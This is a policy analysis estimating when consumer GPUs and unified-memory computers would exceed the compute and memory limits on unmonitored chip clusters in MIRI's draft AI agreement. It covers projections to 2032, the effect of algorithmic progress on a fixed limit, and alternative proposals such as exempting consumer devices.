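The effect on the flagship depends on the memory chips in the next card. Sixteen 3 GB chips make 48 GB, but the four-year trend reaches 58 GB by mid-2028. A 48 GB flagship would be about a year behind the trend and would delay capacity parity from spring 2030 to mid-2031. With a new generation every two years, the first flagship above 80 GB would then arrive in mid-2032 instead of mid-2030.

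According to an analysis cited by Patel and Singh, the HBM shortage will last until at least the end of 2027. If consumer devices gained no memory in 2026 and 2027, the delay would be two years. One to two years is therefore a reasonable estimate for gaming cards, but makers could avoid most of that delay by raising prices instead of limiting memory. Unified-memory machines have already passed 80 GB, so the shortage mainly affects their price. The shortage affects bandwidth less than capacity, because bandwidth depends on how fast the memory chips are and how many the processor connects to. For bandwidth, the late launch of the RTX 60 series matters more than the shortage.

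### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

A limit could also combine the measures in a single score, as the Inference Performance Index does. The index, which Jason Li presented in a report for Epoch AI, estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model works as an agent, carrying out a task in many steps.

A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), describes the workload, in which each request comes with 262,000 tokens of context already in the cache and the chip processes about 1,000 new ones. Memory is important because the contexts are so long, and the score also depends on support for low-precision number formats.

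Newer data-centre chips gain much from this. A GB300 scores eight times as high as an H200, although its 8-bit arithmetic is only about 2.5 times as fast. The world's installed capacity grew 4.6-fold on the index between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026 (90 percent range 4.2 to 5.1), compared with 2.6-fold for 8-bit operations. Epoch AI expects slower growth from here and estimates that Nvidia's next platform will improve on the GB300 by a factor of about 2.2.

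The scores are theoretical and leave out software quality. When Epoch AI checked the index against Kimi K3, a large Chinese open model, a GB300 reached only about half the predicted rate.

The published comparisons concern data-centre chips, but a simplified version of the memory part can rank household machines. Let M be a device's memory, B its bandwidth, W the size of the weights and K the cache for one request. The device can hold

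n = (M − W) / K, rounded down

requests, and because it reads the weights once and every cache once per step, it writes at most

n × B / (W + n × K)

tokens per second in total. Llama 3 8B can serve as the model, though it cannot really handle such long texts. Stored in 8 bits, its weights take 8 GB and each cache about 17.2 GB.

| Device | Requests at once | Tokens per second, all requests | Share of an H100 |
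|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4 | 175 | 100% |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 5 | 95 | 55% |
| RTX 5090 | 1 | 71 | 41% |
| Mac Studio, M5 Ultra | depends on memory | at most 72 | at most 41% |
| DGX Spark | 6 | 15 | 8% |

The Spark holds the most requests of any device in this table with a fixed amount of memory, but it is by far the slowest. The 5090 loses its position in 16 bits, because one request needs 34.4 GB for its cache and another 16 GB for the weights. The card cannot serve even one request, so its score drops to zero. Software that shrinks the cache can raise a device's ranking just as abruptly. Patel and Singh describe a method used in DeepSeek's models that makes the cache roughly ten times smaller than in the original design, which stored separate data for every part of the attention mechanism.

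This calculation leaves out the links between chips, which would put household machines further behind whenever a model needs more than one chip. Epoch AI found that PCI Express, the standard connection for cards in a PC, went from 32 GB/s in 2011 to 128 GB/s in 2023. If it kept doubling every six years, it would reach the 900 GB/s of the H100's links around 2040.

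## When a few dozen devices exceed a fixed cluster limit

In December 2026, 38 RTX 5090s together exceed the computing capacity that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored. In the base case, gaming cards will probably not match the H100 until mid-2032, and by then eight flagship cards would exceed the limit. If the limit also had to fall as fast as training methods have been improving, a single card would exceed it in under three years.

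### The rule and the reasons for it

The draft by Scher and colleagues would monitor every *covered chip cluster*, a set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or of accelerator memory (memory attached to the chips that do the AI work). The limits are

- computing capacity: 16 × 989 = 15,824 TFLOP/s, or a TPP of 16 × 15,824 = 253,184
- memory: 16 × 80 = 1,280 GB

*Article II*, the version of the definitions on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, has no memory limit but explains when separate chips count as one cluster. They do if they are in the same place, if the connections between their enclosures carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. One of its examples is three H100 servers in one building. Gamers who trained a model together over home internet would also form a cluster, however slow their connections.

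Governments would have 120 days to bring covered clusters into declared facilities that inspectors can visit. Owners would keep their chips, but they might have to move a small cluster to a data centre and use it remotely. Sets below the limit could stay where they are, provided nobody combined them to get around it.

Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly because of how long such a cluster takes to train a model. Their draft requires approval for training runs above 10²² operations and prohibits those above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s working in 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed reach the lower threshold in

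10²² / (16 × 1,979 × 10¹² × 0.5) = 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days

An unmonitored owner could break the first rule fairly easily, but reaching the second rule's higher threshold would take two years, a hundred times as long.

The calculation uses FP8, while the H100-equivalent is defined in FP16. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same cluster would need 14.6 days and four years. The shorter FP8 times are the right ones for the training thresholds, because *Article II* counts operations in whatever format the developer uses if that gives the higher total.

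The other reasons are practical. Scher and colleagues point to the small number of private owners and the cost of 16 H100s, about $500,000 in mid-2025. A much lower limit would also be hard to enforce. According to *Article V Chip Consolidation*, the website's notes on the rule, inspectors could easily find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but might find it quite difficult to locate one with fewer than 100.

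### How many devices exceed the limit today

The rule covers only clusters above the limit, so the number of devices needed is the limit divided by one device's rating, rounded down, plus one.

| Device | By TPP | By base-case throughput | By memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | 38 | 76 | 41 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | 32 | 32 | 14 |
| DGX Spark, 128 GB | 127 | 127 | 11 |
| RTX 5090 Laptop | 70 | 139 | 54 |

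The memory limit makes the choice between TPP and base-case throughput much less important for gaming cards. If a regulator ignored the 5090's faster 16-bit sums, a cluster would not reach the throughput limit until the 76th card, but it would already exceed the memory limit at the 41st.

The memory limit weakens the argument about cost. Eleven DGX Sparks cost about $44,000 at their launch price, less than a tenth of the $500,000 the draft cites. They are also much less capable of training, with the combined throughput of 1.4 H100s. At half their rated speed, they would need about 84 days to perform 10²² operations in FP8. Any machine with 128 GB of accelerator memory would count the same toward the limit.

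Thirty-eight 5090s would have cost $76,000 at launch, or about $251,000 at Newegg's lowest price in November 2026. They can draw 22 kilowatts, as much as about 15 ordinary American household circuits supply continuously. Hardly anyone has that many at home, but a rendering company or a university laboratory might. The cards equal 16 H100s in TPP, but they would train more slowly. Their TPP is based on their speed with 16-bit sums, and in FP8 with 32-bit sums they would need 14.5 days to reach 10²² operations, twice as long as the H100s.

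*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) used a similar count to argue against low limits. It equated 100 high-end gaming cards with 33 H100s and concluded that verifying the use of tens of AI chips would also require checking that no one was secretly assembling gaming cards. The ratio matches the RTX 4090's speed with 16-bit sums. In the base case, 100 of those cards equal only 17 H100s, which still exceeds MIRI's limit.

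*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that proposed rules generally do not cover consumer hardware, and cites Scher and colleagues among its examples. That is true of a household with one or two gaming cards, but not of larger numbers of consumer devices. The memory limit could cover an office with 81 ordinary laptops of 16 GB each if their shared memory counted as accelerator memory. Together they would exceed 1,280 GB, and a co-location test like the one in *Article II* would treat them as a single cluster. The drafters presumably do not want to inspect offices, so they would need a narrower definition of memory.

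The draft also sets a second, much lower threshold. Governments would have to make reasonable efforts to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent, so that they notice people building clusters from loose chips. If the threshold applies to each chip, gaming cards would be covered once they match the H100, probably in mid-2030 by TPP. If it applies to each sale, an order for three 5090s already exceeds it, at 1.27 H100-equivalents by TPP.

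### The counts in 2028, 2030 and 2032

The next table projects these counts. The first number in each cell is for the limit of 16 H100-equivalents, and the second is for the possible lower limit of eight. The projections assume new gaming flagships in mid-2028 and every two years after that, with throughput doubling every 3.1 years and memory every four.

| Device and its successors | Measure | December 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Mid-2032 |
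|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | TPP | 38 / 19 | 18 / 9 | 12 / 6 | 8 / 4 |
| RTX 5090 | base case | 76 / 38 | 36 / 18 | 23 / 12 | 15 / 8 |
| RTX 5090 | memory | 41 / 21 | 23 / 12 | 16 / 8 | 12 / 6 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | memory | 14 / 7 | 8 / 4 | 6 / 3 | 4 / 2 |
| DGX Spark | memory | 11 / 6 | 7 / 4 | 5 / 3 | 4 / 2 |
| RTX 5090 Laptop | memory | 54 / 27 | 31 / 16 | 22 / 11 | 16 / 8 |

If throughput doubled every 2.3 years instead, the TPP counts for gaming cards under the higher limit would be 14, 8 and 5. The current shortage may make the memory counts fall more slowly than the table shows. If the 2028 flagship had 48 GB, for example, a cluster would exceed the memory limit at the 27th card instead of the 23rd.

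Owning eight flagship cards would still be unusual in 2032. A small business or hobbyist could more plausibly own four small desktops with a lot of memory, and two would be enough under the lower limit. The argument that few private owners would be affected therefore holds into the early 2030s for gaming cards, but it may fail sooner for unified-memory machines.

The limit of eight comes from the book. A page of its online supplement, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own*, concedes that something would be lost under such a rule. It defends the low number by arguing that a limit that is too low hampers a few people's projects, while one that is too high could kill everyone. A footnote to *Article II* describes 16 as twice the book's clearly safe limit and likely to remain safe for some time.

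That comparison becomes less favourable to a low limit as hardware improves. According to the supplement, nine H100s would cost at least $270,000, so the affected group is very small. Cheaper machines with more owners will later have the same computing capacity, while the limit on that capacity stays the same.

### If the limit has to shrink

A fixed limit also becomes less safe if developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability has fallen threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 16 H100s two years to train today would take them eight months after one year of progress, and 27 days after three. To keep the training time at two years, the limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall threefold a year.

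Hardware growth reduces the number of devices further. If N₀ devices reach the limit today and throughput doubles every D years, the number after t years is

N(t) = N₀ / (3^t × 2^(t/D))

Setting N(t) to one and solving for t gives

t = ln N₀ / (ln 3 + ln 2 / D)

For the 5090, N₀ is 37.8 by TPP, before rounding up. A single card would reach the limit after 2.7 years if throughput doubles every 3.1 years, or after 2.6 years if it doubles every 2.3 years. The expected launch dates give about the same answer, because the mid-2028 flagship would exceed the falling limit on its own by summer 2029.

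The hardware growth rate moves the parity dates by years, but it makes a difference of only about two months here. The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more, as the following table shows for a doubling time of 3.1 years.

| Yearly fall in operations needed | Years until one top gaming card reaches the limit | Years until one ordinary laptop (Apple M5 class) does |
|---|---|---|
| none | 16 | 31 |
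| 1.5-fold | 5.8 | 11 |
| 2-fold | 4.0 | 7.5 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 | 5.2 |

A sudden algorithmic advance could weaken a fixed limit faster than average progress would. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. Another improvement of that size would cut the number of 5090s needed from 38 to six without new hardware.

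The limit may not have to start falling immediately, though. Scher and colleagues set the 10²⁴ threshold below the level at which they expected models to be dangerous, partly to leave room for algorithmic progress. A critic in an online forum thought they had left far too much room, because he calculated that 16 H100s would need 1,981 years to match the largest training runs of the time, which had not caused a catastrophe. But if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the time needed would fall to two years in a little over six years. Even if the critic is right about what is safe, a fixed limit of 16 H100s would become too high long before the end of the decades-long halt that the draft is meant to support.

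### Whether a research ban could keep the limit fixed

Scher and colleagues agree that a limit on hardware alone would not last. They warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if algorithmic progress continued, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. They propose restricting the research that makes training more efficient, which they think is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it.

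If the ban worked perfectly, the first row of the table would apply and a single gaming card would not reach the limit for about 16 years. If the ban let through a 1.5-fold improvement each year, the card would reach it in less than six. The book's supplement predicts that some improvements would occur despite the ban, because people could study existing models and use what they learn to invent more efficient methods. How long ordinary hardware stays outside the rule therefore depends more on how well the research ban is enforced than on Nvidia's product plans.

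The draft's second safeguard is its technical body. The body's director-general could immediately change the size that defines a covered cluster if waiting posed a security risk. After thirty days, the change would need approval from the Executive Council, which would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto.

This procedure makes the limit easier to tighten than to relax. A breakthrough in training methods would justify an emergency reduction. Raising the limit because more gamers now exceed it would require the ordinary procedure and the agreement of both governments, since the growing number of gamers over the limit is not a security risk.

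### Keeping the limit above home hardware

Some members of the public want the limit to move in the opposite direction. The commenter who could accept controls only on hardware too powerful for the home proposed a practical test that would exempt anything that runs from a normal 120-volt outlet.

An ordinary American circuit can supply about 1,440 watts continuously. Four RTX PRO 6000 Max-Q cards draw up to 1,200 watts and have the throughput of 1.8 H100s. If the throughput of Nvidia's 300-watt professional cards keeps doubling every 3.1 years, four of them would match eight H100s at the end of 2031 and 16 around the beginning of 2035. Devices on one circuit would exceed the memory limit much sooner. Six DGX Sparks at 240 watts each would just fit, and their 768 GB already exceed the 640 GB allowed by a limit of eight H100s. If memory doubles every four years, six of their successors would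 exceed the 1,280 GB allowed by a limit of 16 in autumn 2028.

A limit that rose with home hardware would meet the commenter's demand but allow more training. If it doubled every 3.1 years, it would go from 16 to 49 H100s in five years, enough to reach 10²⁴ operations in about eight months instead of two years. With threefold annual algorithmic progress, the limit would have to fall to 0.07 H100s over the same period to remain safe. No limit between 0.07 and 49 H100s would meet both requirements, so the commenter's demand is realistic only if the research ban mostly works.

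Another option is to exempt consumer devices. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that this would probably be acceptable even if gaming cards reached the thresholds for AI chips. There are probably too few of them for anyone to build a large secret stockpile, and an actor who bought a large share of the supply would be easy to notice. Governments also could not practically recall cards people already own, so restricting new ones would do little to stop malicious users.

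These arguments are convincing for projects that need many thousands of cards, but buying 38 would hardly stand out in the gaming market. The paper accepts that malicious actors could still get relatively small amounts of computing power from consumer cards. MIRI's rule is meant to control amounts that small, so a full exemption would leave a large gap in it.

*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay from 2026, defends an alternative called Plan A, a proposed US-China deal that would mainly regulate specialised AI chips and require no licence for a laptop. By Plan A's estimate, training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of all the phones and computers in the world, a number nobody could assemble secretly. If consumer hardware production were on course to roughly double, governments could cap and tax it or require chips that cannot train AI.

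The essay projects that consumer computing power will reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates. That seems late if it refers to throughput, because a doubling time of 3.1 years would double the total around 2029 even if device sales did not grow. The date is more plausible if it refers to the number of devices, or if typical devices improve much more slowly than the fastest ones. In any case, Plan A would leave small private clusters unrestricted for longer than MIRI's rule would, because it targets models that need a large share of the world's hardware. This is less burdensome for private owners, but it would not stop someone from training a smaller model on a few dozen gaming cards.
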